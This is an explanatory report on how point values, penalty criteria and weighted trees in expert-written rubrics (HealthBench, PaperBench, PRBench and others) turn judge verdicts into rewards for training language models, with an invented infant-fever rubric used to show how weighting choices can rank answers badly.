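# Point values, penalties and weighted trees in expert rubrics for language models

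## What a weighted expert rubric is and how its score becomes a reward

A weighted expert rubric is a scoring sheet that a specialist writes for one question or task so that another grader, usually a machine, can score open-ended answers to it. The sheet lists short statements about an answer and gives each one a number. The grader marks each statement as true or false of the answer and adds up the numbers for the true ones. AI developers use these rubrics to test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to train them, with the score as the reward.

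One question in HealthBench, a medical test described below, comes from someone whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone and who wants to fix their posture. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists three of the statements used to grade answers to it. An answer earns 9 points if it gives direct instruction on relieving the strain and improving posture, and 6 points if it suggests texting less and calling more. It loses 5 points if it does not advise seeking professional help for worsening headaches, tingling or weakness, or for new numbness.

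Each of these statements is a *criterion*, and the number is its *weight*, or points. The third is a *penalty criterion*, which describes a fault and has a negative weight. The *judge*, in practice almost always another language model, decides which criteria an answer meets. The word "met" is slightly confusing for penalties, because a judge marks a penalty criterion as met when the fault is present. Wang and colleagues spell this out in their judge's instructions. On these three criteria alone, a good answer to the neck question meets the first two but not the third, and scores 15 points.

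In symbols, let $w_j$ be the weight of criterion $j$, and let $g_j$ be 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. The raw total is then

$$T = \sum_j w_j g_j .$$

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) uses the same weighted sum for the rubric reward, but allows the judge to give a criterion scores other than 0 or 1.

Most expert rubrics grade each criterion yes or no, and the people who commission them largely agree on what makes a criterion gradable. In *PRBench* (2025), a collection of expert rubrics for professional reasoning, each criterion should cover exactly one aspect of the answer, and a majority of readers should agree on the verdict. The rules for rubric writers in *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about pancreatic cancer, add that a criterion should be a complete sentence. Instead of "Discuss with oncologist,"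 the writer has to say that the response should recommend that the user discuss the case with an oncologist. The writers also get several AI-generated answers to each question to test their wording before anyone relies on it.

Some tasks don't need all this work. If a model solves an equation or writes a program, a few lines of code can compare the result with the known answer or run a set of tests. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that such automatic checking is the smallest possible rubric, with one criterion, a weight of 1, and a program in place of the judge. Medical advice has no known answer to compare against. Replies to the neck question can be good with hardly a sentence in common, or bad in unrelated ways. Developers can instead show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second model to predict the choice. That takes a great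 many comparisons, and the paper notes that the resulting model tends to rely on surface features such as length and formatting. With a rubric, the expert writes down once what matters and how much, and the judge only has to apply it.

A written rubric is still an expert's opinion, though. PaperBench, the second main case here, acknowledges that many different versions of its rubrics would have been just as valid.

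### HealthBench and PaperBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, some with laypeople and some with professionals, each ending in a message that the model under test has to answer. According to the documentation for Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a port of the test to open-source evaluation software, 262 physicians across 60 countries contributed, and there are more than 48,000 criteria, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Roughly 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy; the rest deal with the context of the question, the clarity of the reply and the user's instructions. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, work through one of the harder cases, using an answer from their own company's medical assistant. A clinician writes that a hemophilia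 patient has a joint bleed that will not stop and falling blood pressure. The rubric gives +10 for telling the clinician to call for help within the first sentence or two, −10 for failing to direct them to emergency help, +7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and +8 for specific dosing of the clotting factor. The assistant mentioned fluids, but it neither told the clinician to call for help nor gave a dose, so it scored −3. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) restates the protocol and confirms that totals can fall below zero. In April 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which covers consultations, clinical documentation and medical research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

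*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI published a month before HealthBench, tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers by writing the code from scratch. Each paper has a rubric shaped like a tree. The top requirement is broad, such as "the core contributions of the paper have been reproduced", and each level below splits the requirements above it into finer ones, down to *leaves* that an expert who knows the paper could check in under 15 minutes. The judge marks only the leaves, as pass or fail. Each *parent*'s score is the weighted average of its children's scores, with weights that reflect how important each requirement is relative to its siblings. The rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, from 69 for the smallest paper to 1,963 for the largest. Some leaves check whether the right code exists, others whether it ran, and others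 whether the output matches the paper, so an agent can earn partial credit without reproducing any results. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's original authors. The best agent at the time scored 21.0%. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) has since extended hierarchical scoring to other sciences.

HealthBench uses a flat list of criteria that can add or subtract points. PaperBench arranges its requirements in a tree and has no penalties, so an unmet requirement simply adds nothing, and how much a leaf can add depends on its position in the tree.

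### From verdicts to training

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a number, called the reward, and training then adjusts the model to get higher rewards in future. The model being trained is called the *policy*. When the reward comes from a rubric, one round of training goes as follows.

1. The policy writes several different answers to the same prompt. Gunjal and colleagues sample 16.
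2. The judge goes through the rubric for each answer and marks every criterion as met or not met.
3. A formula combines the verdicts into one number per answer. Usually this is the weighted sum, rescaled so that prompts with long and short rubrics are comparable.
4. The training algorithm compares the answers with one another and adjusts the policy so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely and those below it less likely. The usual algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization.

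Then the same thing happens with the next prompt, and so on through thousands of them.

Much information is lost between the second step and the fourth, because the judge returns perhaps ten separate verdicts on an answer and the policy receives a single number. Wang and colleagues stress that this number does not show which sentences earned or lost points. In this basic scheme, the policy is not given the rubric either. If a physician gives one criterion 9 points and another 3 because the first matters more, that judgment affects the policy only through the totals. The arithmetic therefore deserves more attention than it would in a test, where a person can go back and look at the individual verdicts.

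The second step is the most expensive. The HealthBench port in Inspect Evals calls the judge separately for each criterion, often 10 to 20 times for one conversation. In training, grading 16 answers on ten criteria would require 160 verdicts for one prompt in one round. Wang and colleagues save calls by giving their judge the whole list at once and asking for a true or false beside each number. Starace and colleagues estimate that grading one PaperBench attempt costs about $66 with a model as the judge, while a human expert would need tens of hours. That judge reached an F1 score of 0.83 when compared with human grading on each leaf, where 1 would be perfect agreement and random guessing gets 0.49.

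Changing the judge can change a model's score. When Inspect Evals reran all 5,000 HealthBench conversations with a small, cheap judge, GPT-4o scored 0.32, the same as in OpenAI's paper, but the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 0.16 to 0.22.

Training on rubrics improves a model's scores on the tests that developers usually apply. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 23.9% when its reward came from a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric, and 34.8% when the judge was given the physicians' rubrics. Rubrics that a language model had written from reference answers did about as well, at 35.9%, and most of the rubrics elsewhere in the study are of this kind. In these runs the judge read the rubric and gave one overall rating without adding up any weights, so the comparison is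 good evidence for showing a judge the criteria but not much evidence for using point values. They also tried the weighted sum and found it easier to interpret but more brittle and somewhat weaker overall.

*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run that used the scores on individual criteria as the reward. The training data came from 402 instruction-following prompts, each with about seven expert-curated criteria. On 81 prompts set aside for validation, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers meeting every criterion rose from 21 to 30. The same 81 prompts were also used to pick the best version of the model, so the gain is probably slightly overstated.

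Rubric rewards may next be used for long research tasks. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), a judge with a separate rubric for each task agreed better with human rankings of replication attempts than a judge with one fixed prompt. Its scores were also less noisy, so it is better suited to providing a reward. Large developers already use rubric-like criteria to some extent. Shan and Shao find them in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though the reports often document the practice only in part.

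### A worked example: the baby with a fever

Real rubrics are too long to use as a running example, so the rest of this report uses a short invented one. It is for grading responses to a parent who writes that their two-month-old baby has a fever and asks what to do. The criteria imitate what a physician might write, but they don't come from an actual benchmark and are not medical advice.

| Criterion | Points | The answer... |
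|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | sends the parent to urgent care |
| B | +5 | gives the temperature threshold for that age |
| C | +3 | advises on fluids |
| D | +2 | explains how to take a temperature |
| E | −8 | recommends aspirin |
| F | −4 | gives a drug dose without asking the baby's weight |

The highest possible total is 20 and the lowest is −12. Suppose the policy produces five answers, R1 to R5, and the judge marks every criterion correctly.

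| Answer | Criteria met | Sum | Raw total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | A | 10 | 10 |
| R2 | B, C, D | 5 + 3 + 2 | 10 |
| R3 | A, B, C, D, E | 10 + 5 + 3 + 2 − 8 | 12 |
| R4 | C, E, F | 3 − 8 − 4 | −9 |
| R5 (empty) | none | 0 | 0 |

The bottom of the table looks sensible. R4 recommends aspirin and a dose without knowing the baby's weight, and it scores nine points lower than an empty answer.

R1 and R2, however, tie at the top. R1 only tells the parent to take the baby to urgent care. R2 explains how to take a temperature, what reading counts as too high and what to do about fluids, but never tells the parent to go anywhere. The physician who gave criterion A its 10 points presumably regarded it as a *must-have item*, one without which the answer fails whatever else it contains. *PRBench* reserves weights of 8 to 10 for roughly this kind of criterion. But the score is a sum, so the 10 points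 R2 gets from B, C and D together make up for missing A. Making up for a missed important criterion by meeting several lesser ones is called *compensation*.

R3 is a worse problem because it gets the highest score despite recommending aspirin, which the physician considered bad enough for a deduction of 8 points. It also does everything the physician wanted, and the three lesser criteria earn it 10 points. After the deduction, it finishes two points ahead of the answer that only sent the baby to urgent care.

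The grading here is correct, so a better judge would return the same verdicts and the same order. In a test the damage might be small, since someone reading the verdicts would notice the aspirin. In training, the algorithm uses only the five totals, which average 4.6. R1 and R2 are both 5.4 points above the average, so the update encourages them equally. It encourages R3 most, because R3 is 7.4 points above.

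## Assigning point values to criteria

If criterion B in the fever rubric had been worth 4 points instead of 5, R1 would have beaten R2 by one point instead of tying, and training would have favored the answer that sends the baby to urgent care. Experts make choices this small for every criterion they write, usually by picking a number from a scale the benchmark's designers gave them.

### The scales experts use

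Several later benchmarks use HealthBench's range of −10 to +10. The oncology fellows who wrote the rubrics for *PanCanBench* had little guidance on using it beyond an instruction to award points for clinical and informational importance. They seem to have needed far fewer than 20 values, since every positive criterion in the three sample rubrics that accompany the writing rules is worth 1, 3, 5 or 10.

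One of those rubrics is for a question about studies of high-dose vitamin C alongside chemotherapy. An answer earns 10 points for telling patients to consult their oncologist first, 5 for noting that vitamin C lacks FDA approval, 1 for mentioning possible toxicities, and 1 for giving the number of patients in each arm of a trial. A physician comparing the last two directly might well value them differently, but nothing in the procedure prompts that comparison.

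The lawyers and finance professionals who wrote the rubrics for *PRBench* first chose one of six severity levels for each criterion, then a whole number of points within that level's range.

| Level | Points | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | +8 to +10 | The core of a correct and sufficient answer |
| Important | +4 to +7 | Depth, accuracy or completeness that an acceptable answer could lack |
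| Slightly important | +1 to +3 | Optional details |
| Slightly detrimental | −1 to −3 | Minor faults and irrelevant tangents |
| Detrimental | −4 to −7 | Significant errors in an answer that is still broadly valid |
| Critically detrimental | −8 to −10 | Errors that make the answer invalid, harmful or unethical |

Must-have criteria start at +8, and optional ones go up to +7. Critically important criteria are those "without which the response would fail to adequately address the prompt", while important ones are "not strictly required for it to be acceptable". The expert therefore first decides whether a response would fail without the criterion, then chooses among only three or four numbers. The designers expected this to make the weights less noisy and more consistent, which is plausible, but this is their rationale rather than a measured effect.

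Experts can still assign the top point value generously. One finance question asks how a bank can keep its reserve of easily sold assets above the legal minimum during a market shock. Its rubric gives the full +10 to at least four criteria. One of them requires three or more numerical warning triggers, so an answer with two good triggers counts as missing a must-have item, though two professionals could easily disagree about whether that answer fails.

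*MOREBENCH* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with 1,000 dilemmas, uses a much shorter scale. The 53 experts in moral philosophy who wrote its rubrics weighted each criterion from −3 to +3, leaving out zero. A response without a +3 item is "fundamentally flawed or incomplete", a +2 item is a key feature of a strong response but not essential, and a +1 item is nice to have. These six levels are nearly the same as those in the table above, without the finer point values within each level. In ResearcherBench, which *Autorubric* uses to test automated research systems, the AI researchers who wrote the criteria weighted them only from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (a core finding).

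Rubric designers can also collect only the labels and convert them to numbers afterwards. Gunjal and colleagues did this with rubrics that language models had written and labeled. Their weighted-sum reward counted an Essential criterion as 1.0, an Important one as 0.7, an Optional one as 0.3 and a Pitfall as 0.9. They phrased pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so an answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding the fault.

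They set these four values by hand, and other values would have been just as easy to defend. The language models had also assigned each criterion a weight. In a published example about dosing sodium bicarbonate, the essential criteria have a weight of 5 and the pitfall −1. The pitfall therefore counts one-fifth as much as an essential criterion under the model's weights, but nine-tenths as much under the hand-set values.

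### How much a must-have item is worth

In *MOREBENCH*, philosophers gave +2 to 45.9% of the criteria, +3 to 32.8% and +1 to 12.6%. Penalties make up the remaining 8.7%. The language models that labeled the medical rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues put a similar share of criteria in the top category. They labeled 30.7% Essential, 34.1% Important and 22.1% Optional. For science questions, the Essential share was 28.4%. In *PRBench*, the legal experts used both ends of the scale more often than the finance experts did.

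If a third of all criteria are critical, each one can carry only a small share of the score. An average *MOREBENCH* rubric has 23 criteria, and with the published distribution, its positive weights add up to about 47 points. One critically important criterion accounts for 3 of these points, or 6.4%. An answer that misses only that criterion therefore still gets almost 94% of the positive points, even though it is by definition fundamentally flawed or incomplete.

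The sample rubric for a dilemma about a Himalayan expedition gives high point values to a larger share of its criteria than the average rubric does. In the dilemma, a climber shows early signs of altitude sickness, and the team has to decide whether to turn back. Nine of the 18 positive criteria are worth +3 and the other nine are worth +2. One of the +3 criteria requires the answer to concede that the climber's friend appears to want to push forward. That is reasonable to notice, but an answer without it doesn't seem fundamentally flawed.

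On any of these scales, a few lesser criteria can make up for a missed must-have item. Two +2 items outweigh one +3. In the conversion used by Gunjal and colleagues, two Important criteria or four Optional ones outweigh an Essential one. In *PRBench*, two criteria at +5 equal one at the maximum of +10, and three at +4 exceed it. The median *PRBench* rubric has 16 criteria in finance and 17 in law.

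The fever rubric shows how the choice of scale can affect an answer's score. By the wording of the six severity levels, criterion A is critically important, B is important, and C and D are slightly important. Recommending aspirin is critically detrimental, and giving a dose without asking the baby's weight is detrimental. The table rescores the three best answers with those levels. The last row gives +1 for every wanted feature and −1 for every fault.

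| Weights | R1: urgent care only | R2: everything except urgent care | R3: everything, plus aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original points, −10 to +10 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| *MOREBENCH* scale, −3 to +3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Label values from Gunjal and colleagues | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Equal weights | 1 | 3 | 3 |

R1 never comes first, and on the shorter scales it no longer ties with R2. To put R1 ahead of R2 without changing B, C or D, the physician would need to give criterion A at least 11 points, one more than the scale allows. In a rubric with 16 criteria, the points needed would usually exceed the maximum by far more. An expert who wants a must-have item to be decisive needs a different rule, such as a gate.

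An expert also assigns weight unintentionally by deciding how many criteria to write about a subject. In the *PanCanBench* rubric for a question about vegan diets, three criteria worth 3 points each cover digestive changes in pancreatic cancer: enzyme insufficiency, diabetes and blockage of the bile duct. Together they are worth 9 points, almost as much as the 10 points for saying that no diet has definitively been shown to stall the disease. A single criterion about digestive changes would probably have received far fewer than 9 points.

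The rule that each criterion should cover only one thing encourages this kind of splitting. The reviewers for *MOREBENCH* had instructions to look for similar criteria with a disproportionate total weight and adjust their weights.

### Asking what a criterion adds

Most scales are used to rate how important a criterion is. In a weighted sum, a criterion's weight is, more narrowly, the number of points an answer gains when that criterion goes from unmet to met and nothing else changes. Decision analysts, who help people choose between options that differ in several respects, elicit weights in this sense with a procedure called swing weighting.

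For the fever rubric, the physician imagines an answer that meets none of the wanted criteria and chooses one thing to improve. Presumably they would choose sending the parent to urgent care, so that step gets 100. They then rate the remaining steps against it, starting with the most valuable. Suppose giving the temperature threshold gets 40, advising on fluids gets 15 and explaining how to take a temperature gets 10. Scaling the largest rating to 10 gives weights of 10, 4, 1.5 and 1, so R1 now scores 10 and R2 scores 6.5.

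These numbers are invented, and a physician could have chosen them without the procedure. But asking how much the step from unmet to met adds prevents a common mistake. Temperature matters enormously when a two-month-old has a fever, so someone who rates importance in general may give a high number to any criterion that mentions it. Criterion D only covers explaining how to take a temperature, and this parent has already noticed the fever, so meeting it adds little.

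The same question helps set deductions for faults. If the physician would rather a parent read R1 than R3, the deduction for the aspirin has to exceed the 10 points that B, C and D add, but the largest deduction on the scale would only produce a tie.

Swing weighting can also show, before a model is trained on the rubric, that no set of weights matches the physician's judgment. The physician might decide that advice on fluids is worth 3 points in an answer that sends the baby to urgent care and nothing in one that doesn't. A weighted sum cannot express that, because criterion C adds the same number of points to every answer that meets it.

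The top levels of *PRBench* and *MOREBENCH* are defined by what an answer would be like without the criterion, which is close to a swing question. But their experts judge each criterion separately and never have to compare a must-have criterion with several less important ones.

### Weights from pairwise comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two things matters more than to put a number on either. In 1977 the mathematician Thomas Saaty published a method for turning such comparisons into weights, and *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to rubrics.

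Take criteria A, B and C from the fever rubric. The physician judges that A matters more than B, B more than C, and A more than C. In Saaty's original method people also state how strongly they prefer one item, but the version for rubrics records every judgment as the same ratio. With a ratio of 2, the judgments form this table, in which each entry is the importance of the row's criterion divided by that of the column's:

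$$
M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 2 \\ 1/2 & 1 & 2 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
$$

Ideally there would be three weights whose ratios match every entry. There aren't, because if A is twice B and B is twice C, then A should be four times C, and the table has 2. Saaty's compromise is to use the principal eigenvector of the table, which is the set of positive weights $w$ that satisfies

$$
M w = \lambda_{\max} w, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1,
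$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the table's largest eigenvalue. Each criterion's weight is then proportional to the sum of its row's ratios, with every ratio multiplied by the weight of the criterion it refers to. Winning a comparison with a heavy criterion therefore counts for more than winning one with a light criterion.

A shortcut for three criteria is to multiply the entries in each row and take the cube root of the product. This gives $\sqrt[3]{4} \approx 1.59$ for A, 1 for B and $\sqrt[3]{1/4} \approx 0.63$ for C. Dividing each by their total, 3.22, gives weights of about 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. The physician's own points for these criteria were 10, 5 and 3, or shares of 0.56, 0.28 and 0.17.

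The largest eigenvalue also measures how well the judgments fit together. It equals the number of criteria, $K$, when they fit perfectly and is larger otherwise. Saaty's consistency index is

$$
CI = \frac{\lambda_{\max} - K}{K - 1} .
$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is about 3.054, so the index is 0.054 divided by 2, or about 0.03. The physician hasn't contradicted themselves, and the index is above zero only because they used the same ratio for every pair. If they had said that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the index would have been 0.25 and all three weights would have been one third. To compare rubrics of different lengths, Saaty divides the index by its average for random tables of the same size. The result, called the consistency ratio, is about 0.05 here, and users of the method usually accept anything up to 0.1.

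The comparisons determine the order of the weights, but their spread depends largely on the fixed ratio. With a ratio of 3 instead of 2, the same judgments would give 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14. When every entry lies between 1/2 and 2, no criterion can have more than four times the weight of any other, however many comparisons it wins. A must-have item in a long rubric would need much more than that to outweigh all the other items combined.

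Yang and colleagues use a language model to make the comparisons. The model receives the user's prompt, the whole rubric and two criteria, and picks the criterion that matters more for judging a response. Because models tend to be influenced by the order of the options, the method runs each comparison twice, once in each order. It records a preference only if the two results agree, and otherwise treats the criteria as equally important. When the consistency ratio is too high, the model receives its earlier judgments and reasons and repeats all the comparisons. The new judgments replace the old ones only if they are more consistent. The weights depend only on the prompt and the rubric, so the same weights apply to every response to that prompt.

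They tested the weights on six collections of prompts, where each prompt had two answers and a label for the preferred one. A weighting method got credit when the preferred answer scored higher, and half credit for a tie. All methods used the same criteria and the same verdicts from the judge, so only the weights differed. In the table below, "direct" means a model assigned all the numbers at once, and "labels" means it sorted the criteria into importance levels, as Gunjal and colleagues did.

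| Benchmark | Equal | Direct | Labels | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.782 | 0.795 |
| ResearchQA | 0.583 | 0.589 | 0.604 | 0.612 |
| JudgeBench | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.760 | 0.769 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.816 | 0.818 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.746 | 0.762 |

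Directly assigned numbers are only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than equal weights on average, and they are less accurate on two benchmarks. Comparisons gain 2.6 points on average and are the most accurate method on every benchmark. Labels gain 1.5 points and need only one request to the model. This gives some support to asking for a level before a number, as *PRBench* does, but the evidence concerns language models, and human experts may be better at choosing numbers.

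The gain seems to come from asking about one pair at a time. When Yang and colleagues put all the pairs into a single request, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 0.783 to 0.758, slightly below the accuracy with equal weights. Leaving out the consistency check lowered accuracy less on most benchmarks, though on the hard chat questions it fell from 0.818 to 0.804.

The competing method that did best on average lowered the weight of criteria whose verdicts tend to rise and fall together, regardless of their importance. On ResearchQA it reached 0.610, almost level with comparisons. Much of the problem with equal weights may therefore be that they count the same quality several times.

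These results may overstate the method's advantage, because the researchers chose the ratio and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark. However, in a check on four of the benchmarks, every ratio they tried from 2 upward still beat the strongest competitor on average. The gain also depends on which model marks the criteria. With the small model GPT-4.1-mini, accuracy on the RM-Bench chat questions rose only from 0.668 to 0.673.

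More importantly for expert rubrics, they removed any weights that came with the criteria, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model's comparisons are better than a physician's point values. They warn that in healthcare the model may lack the knowledge to judge what matters, and they suggest using comparisons from experts instead. That would be slow, because a rubric with 17 criteria has 136 pairs, and the method queries the model twice about each pair. Still, the comparison weights improved training as well as rankings, producing better policies overall.

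### The case for equal weights

An improvement of two or three points over equal weights is modest, and decision researchers had reason to expect that by the 1970s. Howard Wainer argued in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models: It Don't Make No Nevermind* (1976) that replacing the best-fitting weights in a prediction formula with equal ones usually reduces accuracy only slightly. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes reviewed cases such as predicting graduate students' performance. Adding up the relevant measurements with equal weights predicted better than experts' overall judgments of the same information.

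One reason is that equal weights avoid the errors that come from estimating weights from limited data. An expert's quick choice between a 6 and a 7 also contains errors. The other reason is that when good qualities tend to occur together, almost any set of positive weights gives a similar ranking of the options.

A little algebra shows how much depends on that. Take $n$ criteria, each met by the same share of answers, and let every pair have correlation $\rho$ across the answers. Let $W$ be the sum of the weights and $Q$ the sum of their squares. The correlation between the weighted score and a plain count of met criteria is

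$$
r = \frac{W\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho}}{\sqrt{n\left[(1-\rho)Q+\rho W^2\right]}} .
$$

The four positive weights in the fever rubric are 10, 5, 3 and 2, so $W$ is 20 and $Q$ is 138. If answers that meet one criterion tend to meet the others, with $\rho = 0.5$, then $r$ is 0.96 and the weights hardly matter. If the criteria are unrelated, $r$ drops to 0.85. If answers that meet one criterion tend to miss others, with $\rho = -0.2$, $r$ is only 0.68. R1 and R2 are an extreme case of this, since each meets exactly the criteria that the other misses.

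Equal weights are a reasonable choice when every criterion has the correct sign, the criteria tend to be met together and the true differences in importance are not extreme. It also helps if the scores are used to rank many answers or compare whole models, because individual mistakes average out. A benchmark score over thousands of conversations may meet all these conditions.

A must-have item violates the condition about importance by definition. Yang and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of France, where under equal weights a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing scores higher than the correct answer, Paris. Training can also undermine the condition that answers meeting one criterion tend to meet the others. If some criteria are easier to satisfy, a policy may learn to meet those first, and its answers would then satisfy some criteria but not others.

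The little evidence from training doesn't favor elaborate weights. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the trained model scored 38.8% on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, against 37.2% with the labels. Keeping only the Essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. The choice of criteria apparently mattered more than their weights, much as Dawes would have predicted. But a language model had assigned the labels, so the result is only weak evidence about points that a physician sets.

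### Whether experts agree on the points

If one physician would give a criterion 10 points and another would give it 3, a policy trained on either physician's rubric partly learns that physician's habits. The agreement figures in *PRBench* and *Autorubric* don't rule this out, because they don't measure whether experts would assign the same points. In *PRBench*, independent experts checked whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant to the task, and agreed with 93.9% of them. *Autorubric* breaks agreement down by criterion weight, but it measures agreement between model judges on whether an answer meets a criterion.

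In *MOREBENCH*, a second expert reviewed each rubric, including its weights, and could suggest different values. This reviewer could see the first expert's choices, so the two judgments were not independent, and a reviewer who might have chosen +2 may well let a +3 stand.

*PanCanBench* came closer to a real test, because two oncology fellows independently wrote a rubric for each question and set their own points. A language model then merged the items that meant the same thing, keeping both numbers, and a third fellow decided the final values. In the one merge the paper prints, for a question about treatment options, one fellow had given 10 points to each of four items: treatment depends on the stage of the cancer, surgery is preferred for removable tumors, chemotherapy is the main treatment for advanced disease, and radiation is an option. The other fellow had given the matching items 5,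 3, 3 and 2 points.

Some of the difference between those numbers arises because one fellow gave more points overall. As shares of the four items' total, the first fellow's weights are 25% each, and the second fellow's are about 38%, 23%, 23% and 15%. They still disagree, since the second fellow gave the stage more than twice as much weight as radiation and the first weighted them equally. The matching is also imperfect, because the two fellows had divided the subject differently and the language model had to split up items that covered more than one thing. One example can't show how often experts differ this much. The benchmark reports an agreement of 0.518 between two fellows, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but that figure measures how they graded answers, not how they assigned point values.

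Experts' weights can sometimes be recovered from their overall scores. RiceChem, a dataset of chemistry exams, includes teaching assistants' verdicts on 27 criteria and their total scores, but not the points for each criterion. *Autorubric* used regression to estimate the points that best reproduce the totals. The estimates were close to whole numbers, and for three of the four questions they explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the scores. The assistants had evidently applied a fixed point scheme. If several experts scored whole answers independently, fitting the same regression to each expert's scores could show whether they weight the criteria alike.

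*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compares the weights in 60 expert-written rubrics with separate votes by a panel of five on whether each criterion was essential. Half of the rubrics were for professional work products and half for command-line computer tasks. The researchers excluded 12 rubrics in which every criterion had the same level of support. In the other 48, the average rank correlation between weights and votes was only 0.195, where 1 would mean the same order. In ten of them it was negative, meaning that the experts tended to give more points to criteria the panel considered less essential.

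The panel, however, consisted of five expert personas played by a single language model, GPT-5.5. A low correlation may mean that the model misjudged the task and the expert was right. Five yes-or-no votes also allow only six possible results per criterion, so many criteria tie and their ranking is crude. The finding is weak evidence that a fifth of expert rubrics have their weights backwards, but it is a reason to repeat the exercise with real experts.

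Aich and colleagues also made a measurement that depends less on the order. For each rubric, they calculated the largest share of the score that an answer could keep after failing one criterion that most of the panel considered essential. This share averaged 95%, close to the 94% that an answer would keep after missing one critically important item in an average *MOREBENCH* rubric.

They also deliberately damaged 35 of the rubrics by moving weight from essential to inessential criteria without changing their wording. Of 17 quality measures designed mainly to assess the criteria themselves, 16 did not detect the change. A review like the one in *PRBench*, in which experts approve each criterion without considering its points, would also have missed it.

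## Writing penalty criteria

A penalty criterion is "met" when the fault it describes is present, so a judge has to return "true" for bad answers and "false" for good ones. The judge decides only whether the description fits the answer, and the scoring formula later applies the penalty by multiplying the verdict by a negative weight.

### How judges misread penalties

A judge may mark a negative criterion "true" simply because the answer looks fine, when "true" should mean that the answer has the fault described. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this in its instructions to the judge. The benchmark has 649 open-ended questions about Chinese law and 12,337 criteria, which legal experts wrote and weighted from −10 to +10. In one example from the instructions, a user has lost their job for no reason, and the assistant suggests collecting evidence and consulting a lawyer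 or labor arbitration. The correct verdict on the criterion "provides clearly wrong or misleading legal information" is "false", because the advice is sound. The instructions then repeat the rule in general terms and end with a line indicating whether the current criterion is negative.

*RubricHub* (2026), a large collection of machine-written rubrics, makes the same point in its instructions to the judge, using a question about smoking. The assistant answers that smoking is bad for you, so the criterion "fails to give the user accurate information" is not met. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) has nearly the same passage in a template named after HealthBench, so the wording probably comes from HealthBench.

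The fever rubric shows what a misreading costs. Suppose the judge takes "met" to mean that the answer does well on the point in question. It then marks criterion E, the aspirin penalty, as met for R1, which never mentions aspirin, and R1 drops from 10 points to 2. R3 recommends aspirin and escapes the deduction, so it rises from 12 to 20. If the judge does this every time, each verdict $g$ becomes $1-g$, and the contribution of a penalty of size $w$ changes from $-wg$ to

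$$-w(1-g) = wg - w .$$

Apart from the constant, the answer now earns 8 points for recommending aspirin. Occasional misreadings only add noise to the reward, but consistent misreadings train the policy to commit the fault.

Some wordings make the mistake more likely. When a penalty uses "fails to" or "does not", the judge has to answer no if nothing is missing. Other penalties mention the good behavior along with the fault. In one *LEXRUBRIC* case, an admirer gave the user money over several months and is now suing to get it back as a loan. An answer loses 8 points if it accepts that there was a loan agreement "without questioning that characterization or providing counterarguments". A careless judge could find counterarguments in a good answer, see the word in the criterion and return "true". Chen and colleagues warn their judge that good features in a penalty's text only explain the fault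 and should be ignored when deciding.

Rubric writers get the sign wrong too. A chemistry rubric in Gunjal and colleagues' paper includes a pitfall criterion, weighted −1, that begins "The answer must not incorrectly assume". If a grader reads it literally, an answer that makes no such assumption meets the criterion and loses a point.

Strict grading makes points harder to earn on positive criteria, but it also makes them harder to lose on penalties. Chen and colleagues have their judge return "true" only if the answer matches every part of a criterion, and "false" if the match takes several steps of inference. In the loan case, an answer loses 6 points for advising the user to admit the loan in exchange for lower interest or payment by installments. Advising the user to admit the loan without getting anything in return is even worse, but on a strict reading it loses no points. It is safer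 for a penalty criterion to describe the fault as briefly as possible and leave out its usual circumstances.

Nobody seems to have measured how often judges make such mistakes on penalties. Three legal experts graded answers to 50 *LEXRUBRIC* questions, and the judge agreed with them on 79.36% of the criteria, but that figure combines positive criteria and penalties. *PRBench* also combines them when it reports that the best model judges agreed with experts about as well as two experts agreed with each other.

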